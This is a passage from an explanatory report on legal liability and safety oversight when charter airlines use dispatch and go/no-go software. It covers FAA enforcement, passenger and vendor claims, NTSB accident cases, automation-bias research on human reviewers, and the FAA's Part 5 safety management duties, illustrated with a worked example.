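Boeta's reliance defense failed, but he kept his certificate because he had reported the incident within ten days under the FAA's Aviation Safety Reporting Program. NASA receives these reports and removes the pilot's name before passing them on. Under the 2011 FAA circular that the court quoted, the FAA may still find a violation but won't impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it in time. This protection doesn't apply if the violation involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, or if the pilot committed a similar violation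 in the previous five years.

The word "inadvertent" could be difficult to apply in software cases. The court in Boeta quoted an earlier ruling that a pilot who misreads an altimeter acts inadvertently, but one who chooses not to look at it doesn't. A captain who misreads the program's fuel figure should therefore qualify, but one who doesn't open the official forecast because the program is usually right may not.

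Boeta's reliance was easier to excuse than that captain's would be, because the court found no rule requiring him to recheck the company's authorisation before each flight, whereas § 91.103 requires the captain to know the fuel requirements. Even so, one judge dissented, arguing that Boeta had good reason to check and chose not to.

The court also relied on Garvey v. Meacham (1998), which would help the captain. In that case, an aircraft ran out of fuel four miles short of its destination after the pilot failed to look in the tanks. The NTSB thought that failure was partly justified because the pilot had refuelled the aircraft himself and knew how long he had flown it since. A captain with equally specific grounds for trusting a fuel figure might still qualify, but general confidence in the software is weaker evidence.

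A pilot who doesn't qualify can still ask for a shorter suspension. According to *For the Record FAA vs NTSB*, from the private pilots' association AOPA, the NTSB has held that it can overturn an FAA sanction based on facts that emerge at the hearing. Careful but mistaken use of a program seems like a fact that could count.

### Passengers' claims against the company

The FAA doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt, but an injured passenger has to show that the company's conduct caused the injury. If the jet in the example ran off an icy runway, the missing 200 pounds of fuel would probably have nothing to do with the accident. The shortage would matter a great deal if the engines stopped on the way to the alternate.

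Within the United States, state law governs most of these claims, and many states hold companies that carry the paying public to a very high standard. California's Civil Code, for example, requires them to use "the utmost care and diligence". A company's argument that it bought well-regarded software and trained its staff to use it is weaker under such a standard than under ordinary negligence. In many states, breaking a safety regulation such as the fuel rule is also evidence of negligence.

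The Montreal Convention governs most international trips. It makes the carrier liable, without proof of fault, for a passenger's death or injury in an accident up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit of account based on several currencies), the limit since December 2024. Above that amount, the carrier can avoid liability by proving that neither it nor its "servants or agents" were negligent, or that a third party was solely at fault. A large claim could therefore depend on whether a software vendor is the carrier's agent or a third party. A vendor whose program helps prepare each flight looks more like an agent, but that is an inference.

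### Claims against the vendor

Passengers, and sometimes the charter company, may also sue the vendor. For negligence, they have to show that the vendor was careless in designing, testing or updating the program. For strict product liability, they have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. Strict liability generally applies to products and not to services or ideas, so that claim depends largely on whether a court classifies the software as a product.

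The closest cases concern printed charts made by Jeppesen, now part of Jeppesen ForeFlight. In Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen (1981), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld a finding that an approach chart was a defective product because two of its views used different scales, which made it misleading even though the numbers were right. In Brocklesby v. United States (1985), the same court held Jeppesen liable for a chart that accurately showed a faulty procedure designed by the government.

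Both decisions suggest that software vendors could be liable for wrong output. A plan that looked cautious because the software didn't show that it lacked an alternate might be defective in much the same way as the misleading chart. After Brocklesby, a vendor also can't assume that it will escape liability because the bad data came from someone else.

In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply strict liability to the ideas in a book about wild mushrooms, although people had become seriously ill after relying on it. The court treated charts differently because it saw them as technical tools, and it suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product. The remark about software wasn't necessary to the decision, and other states' courts needn't follow it.

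A fuel calculator is much like a chart because it takes in numbers and produces a figure that a pilot uses directly. When a program weighs a gusty wind against a tired crew and recommends "go", its output is closer to a consultant's opinion, and a court might require proof of negligence. The vendor would also argue that the company had set the wrong thresholds or that the captain should have caught the error. Many states would let a jury divide the fault among the three.

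### Disclaimers, indemnities and A008

Vendors try to limit these risks by contract. A vendor might include a disclaimer that the program is advisory and its accuracy isn't guaranteed, and might cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the past year. For a free program such as Contrails FMS, a cap of that kind would be zero. The contract might also include an indemnity, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses, such as the cost of a passenger's lawsuit.

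| Contract term | Between the company and the vendor | Effect on passengers | Effect on the FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor disclaims accuracy or caps damages | Often enforceable, within limits set by state law | Generally none, since they didn't agree to it | None |
| The company indemnifies the vendor | The company bears the cost | They can still sue the vendor | None |
| The vendor indemnifies the company | The vendor repays the company, if it has the money or insurance | They can still sue the company | The company still answers for the violation |
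| The vendor takes over responsibility for releasing flights | May affect who pays whom | They can still sue the company | A008 overrides it, and it may be evidence of a forbidden transfer |

The FAA's 2018 template for A008 prohibits a company from flying an aircraft under Part 135 if an agreement with the aircraft's owner or lessee "shifts liability and accountability" for the safety of those flights from the company to "the aircraft owner or other parties".

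The clause doesn't appear to cover an ordinary contract between a charter company and its software vendor, because it applies only to agreements with the aircraft's owner or a lessee. A software vendor could be one of the "other parties", but those words describe who receives the liability, not who the agreement is with.

The clause could cover a vendor contract in unusual cases. A charter company that supplied software to another might also lease it a jet, and the clause would then apply to their agreement about that jet. An owner's agreement might also make the software vendor, rather than the charter company, liable for a bad release. The clause forbids this because it bars agreements with owners that shift liability to another party.

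Even then, the phrase "liability and accountability" leaves some doubt about indemnities. An indemnity moves the cost of a claim, but the FAA and the passengers can still pursue the charter company, so repayment alone may not shift accountability. The template doesn't settle this, and a company that wants such a term in an owner's agreement should ask the FAA first.

The company's responsibility for operational control overrides any vendor contract. A008 doesn't prohibit a vendor from repaying the company for losses caused by defective software, but the company can't use the contract as a defense against an FAA charge.

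Payment terms can still matter as evidence of who was in control. *FAA's Illegal Charter Questionnaire* (Reigel, 2020) lists questions that FAA inspectors may ask passengers and lessees when they suspect an illegal charter, including who determined the weather and fuel requirements, who decided to start and end the flights, and who would be responsible for a civil penalty. An inspector could ask a charter company the same questions about its software. A vendor's promise to pay FAA fines wouldn't prove that the vendor controlled the flights, but it would look bad for the company if a log also showed that the program released them without a manager's approval.

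## Whether human reviewers catch bad recommendations

A log showing that a manager approved every release will help a charter company with an FAA inspector, but it can't show whether the manager would have noticed a bad plan. Accident investigations offer some evidence because they describe flights that a second person should have checked. Experiments offer more because researchers can deliberately give people wrong computer advice and count how many follow it.

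The three accidents below are relevant because each company had a procedure for two parties to share control of a flight, and the second party didn't stop the flight. Software didn't recommend any of these flights. We also can't infer from them how often reviewers succeed, because nobody investigates a trip that a careful scheduler cancelled.

### Faxes that nobody had to check

On February 2, 2005, a Challenger jet with eight passengers tried to take off from Teterboro, New Jersey, and its nose wouldn't rise. It ran off the runway at about 110 knots, crossed a six-lane highway, hit a vehicle and struck a building. Everyone survived, but both pilots and two people in the vehicle had serious injuries.

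According to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun and Collision* (2006), the jet was nose-heavy, with its centre of gravity at 12.4% of the mean aerodynamic chord when the forward limit was 16%. With that loading, the nose would not start to lift until about 160 knots, about 25 knots faster than normal. Neither pilot had properly used the available figures to calculate the balance. Even after the accident, the captain couldn't believe that the load had put the jet outside its limits.

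Platinum Jet Management ran the flight but had no charter certificate. It paid Darby Aviation a flat monthly fee to fly under Darby's certificate, and their agreement gave Darby operational control. Before each charter flight, Platinum was supposed to fax Darby the manifest, the weight-and-balance form and a phone number for the crew. But Darby had no duty to check the forms or approve the flight, and earned nothing extra if it did. Darby was apparently unaware of the accident flight.

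On the forms that Darby did receive for other flights, Platinum's pilots had entered various wrong empty weights, which made the jets appear lighter and less nose-heavy than they were. The NTSB concluded that a proper review would probably have revealed the pattern. It blamed the accident mainly on the pilots' failure to load the jet within limits, and listed Darby's failure to maintain operational control among the contributing factors.

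This crash led the FAA to rewrite OpSpec A008, but software can easily recreate the same arrangement. If a program sends a manager a copy of every release but nobody has to reply before the aircraft leaves, the copy is no more of a check than Darby's faxes were.

### The missing conversation in Ketchikan

The manual at Promech Air, an air tour company in Ketchikan, Alaska, was stricter and required both the pilot and a flight scheduler to agree before departure that a flight could be made safely. On June 25, 2015, a Promech floatplane returning cruise passengers to their ship flew into a cloud-covered mountainside, killing the pilot and all eight passengers.

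The NTSB found that the pilot and the scheduler had reached no explicit agreement before any of his tours that day. They had exchanged greetings, and he had radioed her a weather report after leaving on his first tour. The company president, the only manager on duty, had exchanged only greetings with him. The pilot therefore decided alone to start the tour. The probable cause included Promech's "inadequate operational control of flight releases", the pilot's decision to continue into cloud, and a company culture that tacitly accepted hazardous weather.

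People at Promech disagreed about what the scheduler could do. The manual gave her authority to start and end flights. The director of operations told investigators that schedulers had almost no operational control, and the scheduler thought a manager made the final decision. She had learned the job by reading the manual and working alongside others, and received no recurrent training. Even so, the FAA inspector who last examined the company's operational control had rated it satisfactory.

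The NTSB concluded, perhaps optimistically, that a scheduler with more training might have had more influence that morning. One pilot said that when he told the president the weather wasn't good enough to fly, the president replied, "That's just Alaska weather." The president led a group of tours that day through poor visibility and below the minimum altitude. A scheduler who refused to release the next tour would have been contradicting her boss, which weather training doesn't prepare someone to do.

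The accident pilot was also susceptible to influence from other people's choices. Flying alone earlier that day, he had turned back from bad weather. On his next two tours, he was a few minutes behind other airplanes, and he kept going. A safer route over water would have taken about five minutes longer. Investigators cited research showing that people in uncertain situations look to others for cues, and that pilots are more likely to enter a storm if the aircraft ahead did. A recommendation on a screen could be the same sort of cue.

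A competitor, Taquan Air, cancelled its tours that day, and the cruise line moved some of its passengers to Promech. After a fatal crash of its own in 2007, Taquan began requiring four miles of visibility on certain overland routes, including the area where Promech's airplane crashed. A fixed minimum probably made it easier to cancel, because nobody had to argue for cancelling while customers waited.

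The NTSB found weaknesses similar to Promech's in three other Part 135 accidents between November 2013 and July 2015. In one, the staff who assessed the flight's risk had no training in the company's risk programme. In another, near Juneau, the dispatcher had learned mainly by watching a colleague, and the NTSB listed the company's failure to follow its own release procedures as a contributing factor. The four accidents together killed 16 people.

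In recommendation A-17-040, investigators asked the FAA to publish guidance on operational control, which they thought could benefit every Part 135 company. The FAA responded in January 2026 with Advisory Circular 136-5, the voluntary circular on ground specialists, which covers only air tours. It advises companies to have the specialist sign a dated and timed statement that the pilot has completed the risk worksheet and that the specialist judges the flight safe to go. At Promech, a missing signature would have shown before takeoff that the required conversation hadn't happened. But a specialist can sign out of habit without assessing the flight, so the circular's advice to train specialists and give them authority to refuse a flight is at least as important as the signature.

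### The agent who suggested the safer plan

At Hageland Aviation, another Alaskan company, the captain and an operational control agent did talk before the flights of October 2, 2016. They planned the flights by phone and shared responsibility for the release. The captain's Cessna later hit a ridge near Togiak, killing both pilots and the only passenger.

Hageland's procedure required the captain and the agent to agree on a risk level from 1 to 4. They could themselves release a flight at level 1 or 2. Level 3 needed a manager's approval, and level 4 meant a delay or cancellation. The agent checked the forecasts and the airport weather cameras, noticed rain and cloud near the departure airport, and recommended filing an instrument flight plan. The captain argued that the weather was good enough to fly visually. After some discussion the agent agreed, and they settled on level 2.

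The NTSB acknowledged that the release complied with the regulations and company policy. But the routes and altitudes required for an instrument flight would have kept the airplane above the terrain. Investigators blamed the accident on the crew's decision to continue into worsening visibility and their failure to escape it, not on the agent. They said companies should encourage the caution the agent had first shown, and recommended that Hageland train its crews to work with control centre staff.

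The risk form gave the agent little help because Hageland rated every instrument flight at least 2, and this visual flight was also a 2. Both plans got the same score, and neither went to a manager. The agent could have refused to release the flight, but had no rule or number to cite against a captain who knew the route well. Unlike the staff at Darby and Promech, the agent reviewed the flight and came up with the better plan, but then gave it up. A company that tracks only whether its reviewers notice problems would miss this kind of failure.

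### Pilots and dispatchers with a route planner

Experiments can isolate the effect of the computer's advice because every participant faces the same weather. The classic dispatch study, *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights that had run into trouble on the way, each using one of three versions of a planning program.

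In the simplest version, the pilot sketched a route on a map and the computer calculated its consequences, such as the fuel required. In the second, the pilot could also set limits, such as the worst acceptable turbulence, and ask the computer for a route that met them. The third version proposed a route without being asked, but pilots could still sketch their own.

In one scenario the computer proposed a poor route because the program didn't allow for uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who received the proposal automatically were more likely to choose it than those who began by sketching. Cummings's 2004 review, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, reports that 40% of pilots relied completely on the automatic solution. That percentage is imprecise because about ten pilots used each version, but the effect has a plausible explanation. A pilot who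 is given a route may check only whether it seems acceptable, without studying the whole storm as they would have to if they drew the route themselves.

The researchers expected programs like theirs to fail sometimes. In a related paper, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues argued that a program's knowledge is likely to be incomplete for any complex real-world task. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a NASA report, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Smith, McCoy and Layton reported in 1997 that poor suggestions could mislead dispatchers too, even though judging routes was their profession.

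In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found a stronger effect in a cockpit simulator. They gave airline pilots a false engine-fire message while the other instruments showed a normal engine. Every pilot who responded to the message shut the engine down, even though pilots had said in a questionnaire that such a message alone wouldn't establish a fire.

### Experiments with newer AI

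People still follow wrong advice from software much better than the planning programs of the 1990s. The recent experiments with the clearest numbers come from medicine, where a doctor checks a program's diagnosis roughly as a captain checks a flight plan produced by software.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a course on using AI, were given six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, and those who got unaltered advice scored 84.9%. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 23 percentage points.

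The researchers in that trial wrote the errors themselves, so they were testing how doctors respond to a wrong answer, not how often the model gives one. That makes it less important that the version of ChatGPT they used is now well out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which helps patients and passengers but also gives reviewers less reason to check.

Experienced reviewers catch more bad recommendations than inexperienced ones, but not enough to be relied on. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced groups both gave the correct classification about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. An experienced captain is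 therefore a better check than a new scheduler, but may still miss many bad recommendations.

None of these studies tested charter staff. A captain who will be aboard the aircraft has a stronger motive to check a recommendation than a volunteer reading a written case. Captains also face impatient customers and long days, which the experiments left out. The percentages suggest that the problem could be large, but a company shouldn't assume that its own staff would catch bad recommendations at the same rate.

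### When the tool is usually right

Alaska Airlines has used a program called Flyways since 2021 to suggest more efficient routes to its dispatchers. Rose (2026) reports in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* that the airline estimates the program saves about a million gallons of fuel a year. Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations control, said the dispatchers were sceptical at first and feared a tool that would "run rogue and make weird decisions". They changed their minds fairly quickly once they saw the results.

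This is a good outcome for the airline, and the dispatchers may be right to trust the program. But the account comes from managers and gives no figure for how often dispatchers reject a suggestion or how often they should have. The dispatchers' satisfaction could mean either that they have learned when to trust the program or that they have stopped checking it.

Matt Liotta of FlyExclusive told the Miami conference that people double-check AI's answers at first, but then "you get a little bit lazy because it's always right", AIN reports. Eventually, he said, someone who received the work finds the error. Liotta said this had happened to him several times, though he was talking about AI in general and not a dispatch tool. In a charter company, the person who receives the work may be the captain.

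Reviewers can easily miss bad recommendations when careful checking rarely finds one. If a program makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 recommendations and a planner reviews 20 a day, the planner will see a serious mistake about once every 50 working days. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports a similar effect. Volunteers looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

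The software can still make a company safer overall if its reviewer becomes careless. Suppose that planners working without it would make five serious mistakes per 1,000 trips, and that the program makes one. If the reviewer catches only half of the program's mistakes, 0.5 per 1,000 get through, a tenth as many as without the software. The comparison is less favourable if the program's mistakes come in batches, as they would if someone entered the wrong rest rule and the program applied it to every crew for a month.

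### Errors that software catches

In the same accidents, people missed problems that software could have caught. At Teterboro, a simple loading program would have shown that 12.4% was outside the limit, provided it took the jet's empty weight from reliable records. If the pilots had typed in the weight themselves, the program would have had the same problem as the faxed forms. In one of the other accidents investigators compared with Promech's, the operator's dispatch procedures did not stop a pilot from flying past his duty limit, at night when he was not current, and in cloud when the operator had not qualified him to do so. A program with accurate records could have flagged all three problems.

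The Togiak airplane carried software that could have prevented the crash, a terrain warning system that compared the airplane's position with a map of the ground. In the NTSB's simulation of the likely flight path, the system gave a caution 46 seconds before impact and a pull-up warning ten seconds later, which left enough time to escape. Investigators concluded that the crew had probably switched the alerts off for most or all of the flight.

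The crew's reason was understandable, since the company allowed visual flights as low as 500 feet above the ground but the system gave warnings below 700 feet. A pilot on a permitted flight could hear alarms almost continuously. On another Hageland airplane, which crashed in 2013, the NTSB found that the alerts had been off for 76% of the system's 12,206 operating hours. If planning software flags routine, lawful trips, people will probably dismiss its warnings or turn them off too. A company can avoid this by matching the software's warnings to the company's actual limits and, when people frequently dismiss a warning, by examining the warning as well as the people.

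Software may be most useful when it checks a person's plan instead of proposing its own. *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1999) tested this with laboratory staff identifying antibodies in blood. The staff did the analysis themselves, and the program interrupted when it detected a mistake. The program eliminated errors on the kinds of cases it was designed for. A dispatch program could work the same way, letting the scheduler choose a crew and then warning if the pilots have had too little rest.

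### Which remedies have evidence

The best-supported remedy is to have people make their own decision before they see the computer's recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people that compared showing the AI's answer and an explanation with several designs that slowed people down. One of these asked people for their own decision first. The slower designs reduced reliance on wrong answers, but participants tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. A vendor that relies on customer ratings may therefore remove the most effective designs.

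In the earlier example of the jet with too little fuel, the captain could have written down the minimum fuel before opening the program's plan. The captain's figure would have been 3,900 pounds and the program's 3,700, a difference that would have been hard to ignore. This takes a few minutes, which is reasonable for one flight but not for every trip when a planner has 40. The planner could instead do it for a few randomly chosen trips each day and for any trip with marginal weather or a tired crew.

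The evidence that showing alternatives helps is weaker. The pilots in the 1994 study had the tools to explore other routes, and some still took the one they were given. At Togiak, the captain and the agent discussed both plans and chose the riskier one. Alternatives are still worth showing, because nobody can choose an option they don't know about, but the screen should also show how the options differ in risk.

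*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied its sources. A dispatch program would therefore probably help reviewers more by linking to the official forecast than by giving a fluent explanation of why the flight needs no alternate.

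Some evidence also supports using test errors. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) found that participants who experienced a program's failures during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, although their checks were still incomplete. Test errors are safest in training sessions with made-up trips. A company that plants them among real trips needs a reliable way to remove each one before it reaches a crew. It can compare the results with its wider records of when staff override the software.

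Adding a second reviewer may do less than companies expect. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated directions. Training people about automation bias reduced this kind of error, but didn't help them notice problems the automation hadn't flagged. A second reviewer who starts from the official forecast is likely to help more than one who looks at the same green tick as the first reviewer.

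Reviewers also do better when they expect to answer for their work. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports a separate experiment in which participants made fewer errors of both kinds when told they would be accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Captains and managers are already accountable to the FAA, but usually only after something has gone wrong. A chief pilot could ask for an explanation of one ordinary release each week, whether or not it turned out well.

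The company should also make it easy to reject a recommendation. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review an AI's suggestions for labelling images. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. A planner who can approve a trip with one tap but must rebuild it by hand after rejecting it faces the same incentive. Letting the planner put the trip on hold with one tap and having someone else rebuild it would remove much of that incentive.

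## The company's control over the software itself

A company can't count on its reviewers to catch every bad recommendation, but it can decide which software to use, how to configure it and when to accept changes. A federal rule will require every charter company to do some of this by May 2027.

### No design approval for software on the ground

The FAA must approve the design of a flight management computer before it can go into a jet. The worse the effects of a failure would be, the more evidence the manufacturer must produce about the software. Dispatch software on the ground appears to need no such approval. The FAA's design approvals cover aircraft, engines, propellers, and their parts and appliances, and § 1.1 defines an appliance as something installed in or attached to the aircraft. A program on a scheduler's desktop is not installed in or attached to the aircraft, even if a mistake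 in it could put the jet in the same danger.

The FAA approves weather sources, and it authorises cockpit tablets through OpSpec A061, which may cover a planning app once it is on the captain's tablet. Neither approval includes a review of how a program ranks trips. The company's own analysis is therefore often the only formal check before people start using the program, so the company bears more responsibility.

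### The SMS rule

A safety management system (SMS) is a company's documented process for finding hazards, controlling the risks and checking that the controls work. Airlines have needed one under Part 5 of the regulations since 2018. In April 2024, the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to all Part 135 certificate holders.

Under eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems*, companies authorised before May 28, 2024 have until May 28, 2027 to put an SMS in place and send the FAA a declaration of compliance. The deadline was unchanged in September 2026, when Flight Safety Foundation's *Not Just a Date on the Calendar* put the number of affected Part 135 operators at about 1,848. Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* reported in August 2026 that most operators had not yet said they would meet the deadline. Companies that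 applied after the rule took effect need an SMS to get their certificate. A company with the 2027 deadline that buys dispatch software this winter may not yet have to analyse it under Part 5.

Each company must name an accountable executive, who has final authority over the operations under its certificate, controls their funding and staffing, and remains ultimately responsible for their safety performance. This person can cancel a software contract or pay for another planner. The captain still has final authority over the aircraft, and the role doesn't by itself put the executive on the manual's list of people who may exercise operational control. The company must also identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk.

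Part 5 exempts some single-pilot companies from 13 provisions, mostly about internal communication and management duties. For example, these companies don't need a confidential reporting system for employees. They still have to analyse hazards, so a lone pilot who installs a go/no-go program must consider how it could go wrong.

The rule exempts a company only if its pilot is the only person performing any function that directly supports safe operation. That is narrower than the description in NTSB's *Safety and Industry Data Improvements for Part 135 Operations* (2024), which counts about 550 companies with a single pilot or a single pilot in command and describes both kinds as exempt from certain requirements. According to FAA's *AC 120-92D* (2024), a bookkeeper doesn't affect the exemption, but an outside firm that tracks the aircraft's maintenance does. The guidance doesn't address whether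 maintenance-tracking software counts as such a firm. A pilot who runs the program personally has a good argument that it doesn't, but one who pays the vendor's staff to watch the due dates probably loses the exemption.

### A vendor changes the icing score

Part 5 requires a company to apply safety risk management when it introduces a new system or revises an existing one. The FAA guidance counts software as a possible system and lists operational control and crew scheduling as examples. It applies the requirement to any revision related to aviation safety, however small, so a new colour for icing warnings might qualify, but a new logo on the login page wouldn't.

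Suppose a charter company flies 500 trips a month in turboprops that may lawfully fly in moderate icing. Its software adds up risk points for each trip, and any trip with 20 or more goes to the chief pilot. The vendor announces that from December 1, moderate icing in the forecast will count for 6 points instead of 12, because customers have complained about too many alerts. A night trip to a short runway with moderate icing in the forecast now scores 9 + 12 = 21. After the change, it will score 15 and won't go to the chief pilot.

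The company first writes a description of the system, which may need only a page. It has to consider the software's purpose, its operating environment, the procedures around it, the people and equipment it needs, and its interfaces, such as the weather feed and the captain's tablet.

The company then looks for hazards, which Part 5 defines as conditions or objects that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an accident or incident. It can run last winter's trips through both versions of the software. Of 2,000 trips, 120 had moderate icing in the forecast. The old version sent 45 of those to the chief pilot, and the new one would have sent 12. The hazard is that trips like the other 33 will leave without the chief pilot's review.

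The company next rates the risk. Likelihood and severity describe the accident that might follow, not the hazard, so the company has to estimate how often one of these trips would end with an aircraft carrying more ice than it can shed. Under the guidance, it should not automatically assume the worst outcome. The chief pilot and the safety manager both rate the likelihood "remote", but the chief pilot rates the severity "hazardous", because crews usually descend or turn back in time, while the safety manager rates it "catastrophic". In the FAA's sample matrix, remote and hazardous make a medium risk, but remote and catastrophic make a high one. Because the result depends on a judgment about which reasonable people differ, the company should record its reasons along with the rating. The company settles on high, which it considers unacceptable.

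The company could stay on the old version, if the vendor allows it, or restore the 12 points. Instead, it adopts a fixed rule that any trip with moderate icing in the forecast goes to the chief pilot, whatever the score. The rule will still work if the vendor changes the points again.

Before the rule takes effect, the company must evaluate whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It now rates the likelihood as "improbable", which makes the risk medium, so the director of operations, who has authority to accept medium risks, signs for it. Under the guidance, the company should also check whether a control creates new hazards. The rule gives the chief pilot about one icing review a day in winter, up from one every two or three days. That workload is manageable, but the reviews could become routine.

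The last step is to monitor whether the control works. In January, a captain reports heavy ice on a trip that never went to the chief pilot. The software had checked forecasts for the departure and destination airports but not for the mountains between them, and the company's description of the system had omitted this gap. Flight Safety Foundation's article distinguishes a correction, which fixes the immediate problem, from a corrective action, which deals with its cause. Reviewing that one route would be a correction, while adding en-route forecasts to the rule would be a corrective action, and the company would have to assess that change too.

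The company probably also has to tell the vendor. Section 5.57 requires it to notify any "interfacing person" who contributes to the safety of its services and could address a hazard in the operating environment. According to the FAA guidance, competitors typically don't qualify, but a competitor that supplies the dispatch software plausibly would. If Fly Alliance found this fault in Contrails FMS, it would be notifying another charter company, FlyExclusive. One advantage is that FlyExclusive's SMS would have to include a process for investigating such notices, while an ordinary software firm has no such duty under Part 5.

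The company can't do any of this if the vendor changes the scoring without telling it. Part 5 makes no exception for a vendor's changes. The company's contract should therefore require advance notice of safety-related changes, a test copy, and a way to delay or reverse an update. If the program learns its weights from data, the vendor may be unable to explain what changed, and running old trips through the updated program is then the best way to find out.

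### What to record

Part 5 requires companies to keep the results of a risk analysis for as long as the control remains relevant, and the results of monitoring for at least five years. It doesn't require a log of every software recommendation. A company would struggle to monitor the software without one, though, and an entry for the icing trip might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Software version | 8.3, installed December 1, with the company's icing rule active |
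| Inputs | Forecast issued at 11:40, showing moderate icing between 6,000 and 12,000 feet, plus the aircraft, crew and load |
| Recommendation | Go at 14:30, 15 points |
| Decision | Chief pilot refused 14:30 and approved 17:00 |
| Reason | A pilot who landed at 13:10 reported ice building faster than forecast |
| Outcome | Left at 17:05, no ice reported |

Without the version number, nobody could tell later whether the 15 points came from the old weights or the new ones. The log should contain a copy of the forecast, because a link may lead to a newer forecast. If a language model wrote the recommendation, the company should save the full text because it may not be able to reproduce it.

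### Reading override rates

The log also lets the company calculate how often its staff override the software. Suppose they overrode 10 of 500 recommendations in November and 2 of 500 in December, after the company installed a new version. The new version may be better, or staff may have stopped checking its recommendations.

The override rate alone doesn't show how well staff catch bad recommendations. If the software made two bad recommendations in December and staff rejected both, the rate is 0.4% and they caught every one. If it made 22 and staff rejected two, the rate is still 0.4%, but they accepted 20 bad plans.

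To find out, the company could pick 50 of the 498 accepted recommendations at random and have someone plan those trips without seeing the software's answer. If two of the recommendations are bad, the estimate for all 498 is about 20. A sample of 50 can easily miss a problem that affects 3% or 4% of trips, so finding no bad recommendations wouldn't rule out such a problem. The company would learn more by checking extra trips of the kind the update affected.

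It should also separate the overrides by direction. Perhaps seven of the ten overrides in November stopped or delayed trips that the software had rated "go", while both overrides in December released trips rated "no-go". In that case, nobody overrode a "go" rating in December, which deserves a closer look for a winter month.

### Manuals, training and outages

Several other duties apply when the software changes. Some come from Part 5 and others from Part 135 itself.

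| Subject | Legal duty | Good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Keep it current, show the date of the last revision, and give changes to flight crews and the FAA | Name the software version that each procedure assumes |
| Training | Train managers and employees for their SMS duties, and keep the records while they work there | Have everyone on the operational control list work through sample trips in the new version |
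| Explaining changes | Tell employees why a safety procedure has changed, and keep the message for 24 months | Include a trip whose result would now be different |
| Outages | No specific rule for dispatch software appears to exist, but every duty about fuel, rest, weather and approval continues | Keep a written fallback and practise it |

According to the FAA guidance, the manual revision itself triggers safety risk management, though for a trivial edit this can mean just ticking a box marked "no hazards identified".

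The FAA authorises electronic signatures, records and manuals through OpSpec A025. Before the company uses the program for required records, it should check that its A025 covers the program. eCFR's *§ 135.63 Recordkeeping requirements* requires, among other records, an individual record for each pilot, which the company must keep at its principal business office or another place the FAA has approved. If the only copy is on the vendor's servers, the company should ask its inspector whether that is acceptable. It should also make sure it can export all its records, or it may lose them when it changes vendors.

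A total outage is easy to notice, and a small company can fall back on the official forecast, a paper risk form and a telephone, though it may have to fly fewer trips that day. A partial failure is more dangerous because the screen can look normal, as when the weather feed stops at noon and the program keeps scoring trips on the noon forecast. The program should show the age of its data and stop making recommendations when the data are too old. Part 5 doesn't specifically require this, but an outage or a frozen feed is a foreseeable hazard that the company should identify when it first analyses the software.

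### What the inspector can demand

The FAA doesn't review an existing Part 135 company's safety management system (SMS) before the company puts it into use. According to the FAA's *Part 5 FAQ* (2025), the company checks its own compliance and submits a declaration of compliance signed by the accountable executive or another senior manager. FAA inspectors then examine the SMS during routine surveillance, and may first contact the company to ask for a copy of its SMS procedures. For new applicants, inspectors examine the SMS during certification.

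After that, the principal operations inspector can ask for "all necessary information and data" showing that the SMS meets Part 5. For the icing update, that would reasonably include the system description, the risk rating, the director's acceptance and the monitoring results. The inspector can also ask for the pilot records and the current manual. The legal basis for requesting override rates is weaker, since no rule requires the company to calculate them, but if it doesn't calculate them, it would need other evidence that it monitors the software.

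Section 5.9 binds the certificate holder and gives the inspector no power to demand the vendor's source code, which the company doesn't have and so can't provide. But if the company can't explain what changed in version 8.3, it will have trouble showing that it analysed the change.

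## How airline, drone and European rules place responsibility

Part 135 has no general rule about where the person who approves a flight must be. A director of operations can release a charter flight from home, using a vendor's flight plan on a laptop, if the company's manual and OpSpecs allow it. In 2024 Congress decided that airline dispatchers should not have the same freedom over where they work.

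### Airlines: a certificated person in a known place

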